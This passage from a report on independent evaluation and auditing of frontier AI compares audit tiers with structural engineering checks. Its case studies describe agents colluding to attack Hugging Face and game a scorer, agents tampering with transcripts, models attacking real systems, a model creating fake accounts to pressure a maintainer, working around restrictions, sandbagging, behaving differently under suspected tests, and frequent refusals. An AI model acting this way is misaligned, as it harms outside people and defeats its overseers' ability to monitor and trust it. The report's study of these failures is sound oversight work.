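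The requirement for outside evaluation before release is in a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's page about the code. Signatories to the chapter, published in July 2025, promise to have qualified external evaluators test their models in addition to their own staff (European Commission, 2025). The tests cover four specified risks (loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), plus any others the developer identifies.

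An evaluator counts as "independent external" only if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. This resembles the managerial and financial independence in IEEE 1012. The definition doesn't specify when a fee creates dependence. An evaluator that earns 60 percent of its income from one developer may not survive losing that contract, while one that earns 2 percent can afford to lose it.

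Under the code, evaluators should also have enough computing power, suitable information about the model and its training, and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards. For most risks, the code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for the evaluation. The developer may not store or analyze the evaluators' tests without their permission, because it could otherwise train the model on the questions.

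A signatory can do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. For this, the developer must:

- foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm
- find that the new model scores no higher on up-to-date benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk
- know of no other difference, for example in the model's safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

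Suppose an earlier model answered 60 percent of the questions in a test of dangerous biological knowledge. A cheaper model that answers 55 percent might qualify for the exemption, while one that answers 75 percent would not. The exemption is reasonable in principle, because it lets scarce evaluators concentrate on new capabilities. However, the developer judges the similarity, so a self-check determines whether an outside check happens. ISO 26262 addresses the same problem by requiring its most independent level of review for the hazard ratings. The reference model may also predate the code, so it may never have been evaluated externally.

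The second exemption applies if the developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer may then go ahead, but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Without this exemption, a shortage of evaluators could block every new model, much as a shortage of specialists held up tall buildings in England. But the exemption might also leave a developer that offers too little money or time with no outside check. Singapore and Germany have no such exemption for a large building whose developer cannot find a checker.

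### American laws and proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new model, they must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in those assessments. A company could apparently comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part.

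New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to the Californian law, and it too relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports instead of compulsory outside review. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both laws, and a newer one in Illinois, as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on this approach. Disclosure lets customers and journalists find out that nobody outside a company checked a model, but usually only when the model is released.

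At the federal level, outside review depends on a promise by AI companies. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company will work with an "independent external auditor" that assesses whether its internal controls work, and that a board committee will evaluate the auditor's reports.

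In December the companies agreed to hire these auditors by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a first committee meeting by the end of January. But the pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord would give each of the six companies a third-party check regardless of what its models can do, so the check does not become stricter as the stakes rise. The committee could help protect auditors from the managers whose work they review, if its members are independent of those managers.

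Two weeks before the accord, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for much more. In their letter, which ARI (2026) (Americans for Responsible Innovation) posted, the groups argued that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow, and that audits must be both mandatory and independent. Three proposals in Congress would go some way toward this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

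| Proposal | Who tests the models | How far the government can go |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Must approve an advanced model before its release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Can set safety standards, block models and limit how fast capabilities grow |

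The MONITOR Act most resembles British technical approval. The independence of its verification organizations would depend heavily on who chooses and pays them, as with the auditors in Gujarat. The SAFE AI Act avoids that question by using government staff. These evaluators would also test models before a company uses them internally, so a developer could not delay the check by keeping a powerful model to itself. But evaluators who spend every day with the developer's staff could still come to share the staff's assumptions, and a government may struggle to recruit enough evaluators.

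The original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, set different requirements, including independent audits, for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Grading by size spares small companies the cost of an audit, but size works as a proxy for harm only as long as small companies cannot build dangerous models. None of the three proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed.

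### What triggers outside review at the developers

The leading developers have written their own rules, which grade models by possible harm. Each company defines capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could substantially help someone with little training to make a biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards and closer internal review, but outside review is tied much less closely to these thresholds.

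OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with third parties when "available and feasible". It may also have outsiders test its safeguards, particularly for models above the High threshold, and an internal safety group can ask independent experts for their opinion. An outside check is more likely when the danger is greater, but OpenAI decides whether it happens.

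Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before the release of a model that reaches a "critical capability level." The company reviews the safety case internally. It also uses external testers, but does not automatically require them at any capability level.

Anthropic made a firmer commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026). The company publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and in certain circumstances it must have outside experts review those reports. The requirement was meant for more capable models than Anthropic had at the time, when it was still trying out such reviews. The reviewers see the report with few or no deletions and publish their assessment of the company's reasoning, so their access is good and their right to publish is strong. They should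 have no major conflicts of interest, but Anthropic appoints them.

Most outside evaluations take place under less open terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which each developer negotiates a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator and sometimes does not disclose the evaluator's name. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has proposed a common standard that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

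If a developer can veto publication, the public may see only favorable reviews. Suppose a company commissions ten evaluations, three evaluators find serious problems, and the company releases only the other seven. Each published report may be accurate, but a reader would conclude that every evaluator was satisfied. Requiring developers to announce each evaluation when it begins would show that three reports were missing, without forcing anyone to publish sensitive details.

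### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a more systematic arrangement, in which an AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how much someone relying on an audit must take on trust. In these audits, auditors examine a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with regulations, good industry practice and its own policies.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can see | Main safeguards of independence | Estimated cost |
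|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system's outputs, and a few internal documents | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the system's inner workings, decision records and staff | Accreditation, waiting periods for people who change sides, several sources of income | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions | Several auditors, paid by someone other than the developer | Several million dollars a year |
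| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, including the computer hardware | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, try for a limited time to break the safeguards, and interview key staff. After three weeks, they might report that they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They accept most of the company's statements without checking them, so they could miss a hidden system or a policy that staff ignore in practice. Brundage and colleagues consider this the highest level reached in current practice.

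AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, remove the safeguards to see what the model can do without them, and check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly on a test. They also confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. Such an audit can reveal carelessness and test results the company selected because they looked good. The auditors still assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

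At AAL-3, the auditors may examine any system or decision and watch major decisions as they happen. They track how the company uses its computing power, so a large secret training run would leave some of that power unaccounted for. A separate oversight body receives the full reports and can inspect the audit. Most attempts at concealment should fail, but this depends on the monitoring tools working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

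AAL-4 should hold up even against a wealthy company or government determined to cheat. The auditors would use records that nobody can alter unnoticed, take apart samples of hardware, inspect sites without warning and pay rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to the verification of arms control treaties and suggest that the United States and China might need it for an agreement on AI safety. An AAL-4 audit could still miss a method of evasion that no one had thought of.

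In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

The levels resemble the tiers of checking in structural codes but define independence in more detail. At AAL-3, the developer no longer funds the checks. At AAL-4, the teams should have no shared dependencies, so that they are less likely to miss the same problems.

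The scheme has no counterpart to the consequence class. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers whose systems are no more than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the frontier. They think higher levels suit greater risks and companies with strong incentives to cut corners, but they deliberately leave the thresholds open. For now, the recommended level depends on how advanced a company's AI is, not on what the AI is used for, so a leading model that drafts advertising would get the same level of audit as one that controls a chemical plant.

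Auditing a whole company makes it harder to match the check to a particular use, but it reduces the gaps left by auditing a single product. A favorable audit of a public chatbot can mislead if the same company runs a riskier model internally, or later gives the chatbot access to new tools. Guarding the product well also does little good if thieves can copy the model from a poorly guarded server. The review of the Florida footbridge had a similar gap.

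Brundage and colleagues regard payment by the audited company as a risk at every level. They want progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026, before the industry grows much further. Auditors in other fields often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their income as a threat to their independence. That limit would be hard to meet in AI because there are few leading developers. An auditor that earned all its income in equal shares from the six companies in the White House accord would get about 17 percent from each.

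Many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits. The paper also describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. Even so, a million dollars is little compared with what a leading developer spends on training a model. A shortage of qualified people is likely to be a bigger obstacle than money.

### A check that loosens with experience

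All these schemes set the level of checking from what a system can do, what it is for or who made it. A pilot in Utah also takes account of how long the system has been in use. Since October 5, 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

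| Patients | What a physician checks |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Decisions, after the fact |
| After 500 | A weekly sample |

The stakes stay the same throughout, because the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Only the evidence about how often it makes mistakes changes. Structural engineers could hardly adjust their checks using such evidence, since nearly every large building is a new design and few designers complete 500 of them.

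A simple calculation shows how much the early stages can reveal. Suppose the system makes a serious mistake in a fraction p of cases and the physician notices every one. The chance that the first 100 patients produce no mistakes is

(1 − p)<sup>100</sup>

If a system makes a dangerous mistake in 3 percent of cases, it has about a 5 percent chance of making none in 100 patients, so a clean record over 100 patients is good evidence that the true rate is below 3 percent. A clean record over 500 patients lowers that limit to about 0.6 percent. But a system that makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 cases has a 95 percent chance of making none in 500.

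For acne creams, that is probably good enough. For a drug that could kill, a regulator might need tens of thousands of closely checked cases before relaxing the checks. The record also applies only to the version that was checked. If the company replaced the underlying model after patient 500, the weekly samples might take a long time to reveal a new kind of mistake, unless the count started again from zero.

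## How well have inside and outside evaluations caught problems in AI systems?

Developers and outside evaluators have both found serious problems in AI systems, but often late. In 2026, outside reviewers pointed out that Anthropic's public risk report gave an incomplete picture of how much AI was speeding up its research, which they could tell from reading the private version. For eleven months, Anthropic failed to run its biological-weapons filters on its contractors' chats. A British government institute discovered that AI models had acted against real people during its own tests. Many models now also recognize likely tests, which can mislead both inside and outside evaluators. These cases do not show how much independence helps by itself, because the evaluators also differed in access, time and skill.

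### Two developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results that August. They relaxed some of the outer safeguards so the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than its own Claude models did. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but also got more wrong.

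The exercise combined a separate organization, separate methods and a high level of skill, which few outside checks do. But each company tested the other's models through the interface that paying customers use, so neither could examine the other's training data or internal records. The models were also already on the market, so no finding could delay their release. Incentives were mixed too, because a company gains from exposing a competitor's faults but may go easy on a competitor that is testing its own models in return.

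### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. One section of these reports covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage.

In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less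 than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for R&D acceleration.

Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was. A team that had read only the public report could not have noticed this, however independent it was. METR could criticize the omission because it had access to the private version, and its independence probably made it more willing to publish the criticism.

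METR also made its own estimate of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free in the analysis. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they had performed.

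The staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that merges many tests into one score:

| Method | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
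| Alternative ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

This range is too wide to prove that Anthropic had passed a factor of 2 by July, but it supports METR's narrower point that "roughly two" would have been the more informative description. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

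Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down.

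Mowshowitz (2026) infers in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access might have interpreted it differently, and the public cannot check whether one would have.

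METR's position also had weaknesses unrelated to payment. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions. Depending on developers for information, like depending on them for income, may make an evaluator hesitate to offend them.

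METR has nevertheless published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) judged that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published this review alongside an updated one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

### What outsiders added on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real platform where developers share AI models.

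OpenAI invited two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

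That motive matters for preventing another attack. A company that thought the agents attacked to get the answers might only guard the answers better, and later agents given impossible tasks would still have a reason to attack the scorer.

The investigators also improved the evidence. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises. After they raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had assembled the data, the company invited them back for two more days. They pointed out gaps in the transcripts in their second report, so OpenAI supplied a fuller set and invited them back again. They learned only on the third visit that a label they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have published a less complete account with at least one misunderstanding.

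Even with six days, the investigators could not read everything. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. These agents may also share blind spots, as panels of AI judges do. Some agents had also tampered with parts of their own transcripts, although the examples the investigators saw were small and easy to spot.

OpenAI drew on the investigation for its own report on the incident. The outside team did not see that report before publication and was not asked to confirm it, so the two accounts are only a partial check on each other.

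The larger limitation was the scope. The agreement with OpenAI excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how far the attackers got, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were adequate (Greenblatt, 2026). According to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. This was also out of scope, so the team could not examine whether anyone should have noticed the problem two months earlier. The public board that investigated the Florida footbridge did not need the designer's permission to examine such questions.

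According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller investigation would require, among other things, running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behavior.

The terms of METR's engagements varied widely in 2026. The lightest engagement was Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk that models pursue goals their developer did not intend.

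| Subject | What the reviewers could see | The developer's rights | What the developer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models at Anthropic | Internal risk report only | To redact any part or veto publication | Nothing |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic | Private report, internal data, about 15 interviews | To redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
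| Hugging Face attack | Messages, about 1,300 transcripts, answers from staff | To redact non-public information | Some figures, and all but 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning |

The only review from which Anthropic removed nothing was the one over which it had the strongest rights. One likely reason is that its reviewers had seen less that the company would want to hide. Deeper access helps an evaluator find problems, but the public may then have to take more conclusions on trust.

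### Problems that Anthropic found late

A developer can search far more records than any outside team has received. That does not guarantee that it will search them in time.

Since May 2025, Anthropic has used automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on chats with the company's contractors until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report. Testing the filters would not have revealed the gap, since filters can work perfectly on the chats that reach them. Someone had to check where the filters were running, much as an inspector has to check that a builder installed the bolts in an approved drawing.

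Anthropic found a second problem when it searched its records of past tests. Between July and September 2026 it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the July cases to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The same partner had built all four evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The connection stayed open even though two organizations were involved, and an outside partner gives little protection if each side can assume that the other has checked.

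That search also shows why such incidents are easy to miss. Four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. If an automatic monitor raised a false alarm on only one transcript in 100,000, it would raise 4,810 of them, or about 1,200 for each real incident. Staff can narrow the search if they know what they are looking for, which nobody did before the first incident.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported a wider set of cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, and called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report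 it "unacceptable".

Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has also tried to catch problems sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors tests as they happen. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a search of old transcripts, the classifier can prevent harm, but only for the kinds of behavior its designers anticipated.

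It is hard to judge inside checks from self-reported failures. Anthropic's checks did eventually catch these problems, and the company published them. But the reports cannot show how many problems it has not found, and a developer that searched less carefully would have had fewer to report.

### A failure at a public institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models, including some unreleased ones. It is independent of the models' developers in organization and management, but its tests went wrong in July 2026.

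AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, to learn what they can do. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute later identified 19 instances of unsanctioned action by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

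The evaluators contributed to the problem. They set tasks with no apparent solution, which AISI believes pushed the models toward more extreme methods. Cyber Daily reports that the evaluators also didn't tell the models to avoid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear to them that models with safety training needed such instructions. OpenAI's agents had also received impossible tasks by mistake before the Hugging Face attack, so an inside and an outside evaluator made a similar mistake in the same month.

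The security team caught the incident by watching network traffic, which could reveal a problem that an evaluation based on a model's answers or task score was not designed to measure. The difference in method may have mattered more than which organization employed the people who noticed, as when a hand calculation exposes a software bug.

### Models that suspect a test

An evaluation is informative only if a model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Unlike a bridge, whose strength does not change during an inspection, a model may act differently if it suspects a test. A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

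AI models now often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96 percent of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the same research, adds that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

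Anthropic used a stricter measure in its own tests of Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the results:

| Model | Transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice |
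|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

The 96 and 43 percent figures can both be true, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought. cheema objects that Anthropic reported how often awareness mattered but gave little idea of whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

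Simple arithmetic shows why that missing information matters. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, r its rate of misbehavior when it suspects nothing, and q its rate when it is suspicious. The evaluator observes

(1 − s) × r + s × q

Suppose the model misbehaves in 10 percent of runs when it suspects nothing, and suspects a test 96 percent of the time. The result then depends almost entirely on how it behaves when suspicious:

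| Misbehavior when suspicious (q) | Misbehavior the evaluator observes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 19.6% |

In the first row, an inside team and an outside team that each ran 500 tests would expect to see about 2 bad runs each, instead of the 50 each would expect if the model did not detect that it was being tested. The two results would seem to confirm each other, but they would agree because the same distortion affected both sets of tests. Changing who employs or pays the second team would not remove that distortion.

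The evaluators could look only at the tests in which the model expressed no suspicion. But 500 tests would include just 20 of those, and even a model that misbehaves 10 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of behaving well in all 20. The model may also suspect a test without saying so.

A test that finds no problems is hard to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four advanced models and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging research, though refusals were frequent. This offers some reassurance, but how much depends on how closely the tests resemble real work.

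A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behavior worse. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and ran it again. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. But it also attacked in many situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief about the test cannot fully explain its conduct.

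Anthropic reached a similar result in its September assessment of its own four incidents. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still took offensive actions. An inside and an outside team found the same pattern in different incidents, which is stronger evidence than either team's finding alone, though both studied the same model with similar methods. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

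Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The formula is consistent with either explanation. The observed rate can fall because the model has become safer, or because it suspects a test more often and behaves well only when it does, so more tests of the same kind would not settle the question.

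Records of ordinary use would help, because real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Developers hold those records, so outside evaluators can use them only if the developer grants access or a law requires it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limits of its assessment, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

### What can be compared?

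If one tier found more problems than another, its independence is only one of several possible reasons, so the counts alone can't rank the tiers. Anthropic's staff could search 481 million transcripts, while the outsiders at OpenAI had about 1,300. METR spent eleven weeks on one question at Anthropic and six days on the Hugging Face attack. AISI's security team monitored a network, while OpenAI and Anthropic ran standard tests on each other's products.

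Outside evaluators in particular may be getting less time to test models. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), some testers say they now get far less time to study models before release. If outside evaluations start to find fewer problems, shorter deadlines could be the cause, even if the evaluators are as capable and independent as before.

The published cases are also a selection because, as with building collapses, they include only problems that somebody both noticed and disclosed. METR could publish what it learned only within limits the developers had agreed to, and the companies and AISI decided how to describe their own failures.

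Planting a known fault in a model removes part of this difficulty, as planted errors did in the surveys of structural checkers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from AISI, did this to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. The study did not compare inside and outside teams, so it cannot show whether an outside team would have done better.

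A fairer comparison between inside and outside evaluators has recently become more practical. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. An inside team and an outside team could now examine the same model with the same records and deadline, and write down their findings before talking to each other. Comparing the findings would show which problems only one team had caught, and planting a few faults would help reveal what both had missed.

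## How could the structural scheme be adapted to AI decisions, and where does it fail?

Regulators could classify each use of an AI system by how much harm a single fault would do, and require a more independent checker for each higher class. In an illustrative calculation, a tool that summarizes text needs only a self-check, a hiring filter needs a check by a separate team, and an agent that runs a power network needs a check by a separate organization. The check required for the hiring filter changes if more than three employers use copies of it. The scheme works least well where AI differs most from construction. AI has no settled design code, its systems change often, and few people are competent to check them.

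### Existing proposals

Canada's federal government already grades the review of automated decisions by their impact. Before a department lets software make or support decisions about people, it fills in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk. Among other things, they cover how long the effects of a decision last and whether anyone can reverse them. The score puts the project in one of four levels, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets a minimum review for each:

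| Impact level | Minimum review |
|---|---|
| I: little or none | None |
| II: moderate | One expert |
| III: high | One expert |
| IV: very high | Two experts and two independent reports |

More experts review the projects with the highest impact, but the experts don't have to be more independent. The department chooses them and may pay them, and the government only recommends choosing them from outside it.

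Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, come closer to the structural codes. They grade an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on each of three scales, and the lowest of the three becomes the overall grade. They suggest these minimums:

| Use | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI tools share with the agent | Who could alter the evidence |
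|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | The same organization, but a second team (1) | Some tools or hosting, but not the model version (1) | The AI provider, but not the agent (1) |
| High risk | A separate organization that the audited one pays (2) | At most a cloud service (2) | Nobody, once the record exists, without leaving a trace (2) |
| Safety-critical | A body that a third party appoints and pays (3) | At most a cloud service (2) | Nobody, even while creating the record, without leaving a trace (3) |

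Ghanem and Al-Bander take the risk of the use as given and describe the minimums as placeholders until someone measures how well such audits work.

Other researchers have argued for the general principle that checks should be more independent where the consequences are greater. Matthews (2023), in *Practical Strategies for Regulation and Risk Management from the IEEE1012 Standard*, a paper for the engineers' association IEEE-USA, proposed applying the standard's approach to AI regulation. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries. Public bodies were more involved where the potential harm to outsiders and the uncertainty about risks were greater. For example, aviation authorities take part in every step of an aircraft audit, but for radio devices the government only supervises private auditors. The comparison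 doesn't show whether these arrangements work.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews publications about auditing whole AI systems. Over half of the publications specified no role for the auditor, and most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. Two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals.

None of these proposals combines defined consequence classes with the four tiers of structural checking and a test of whether each tier is worth its cost. The classes, their matching to tiers, and the worked figures below are new. They borrow from these proposals, but nobody has tried the combination in practice.

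### Model, deployment or single action?

Structural engineers classify buildings rather than the steel in them, because the same steel can go into a greenhouse or a grandstand. An AI model is more like the steel, so an adapted scheme would classify each use of a model rather than the model itself. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, give the example of one model that drafts emails and screens job applicants, where only the screening may need an outside evaluation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a similar example from banking, in which an agent that makes irreversible payments with little review belongs in a different tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model.

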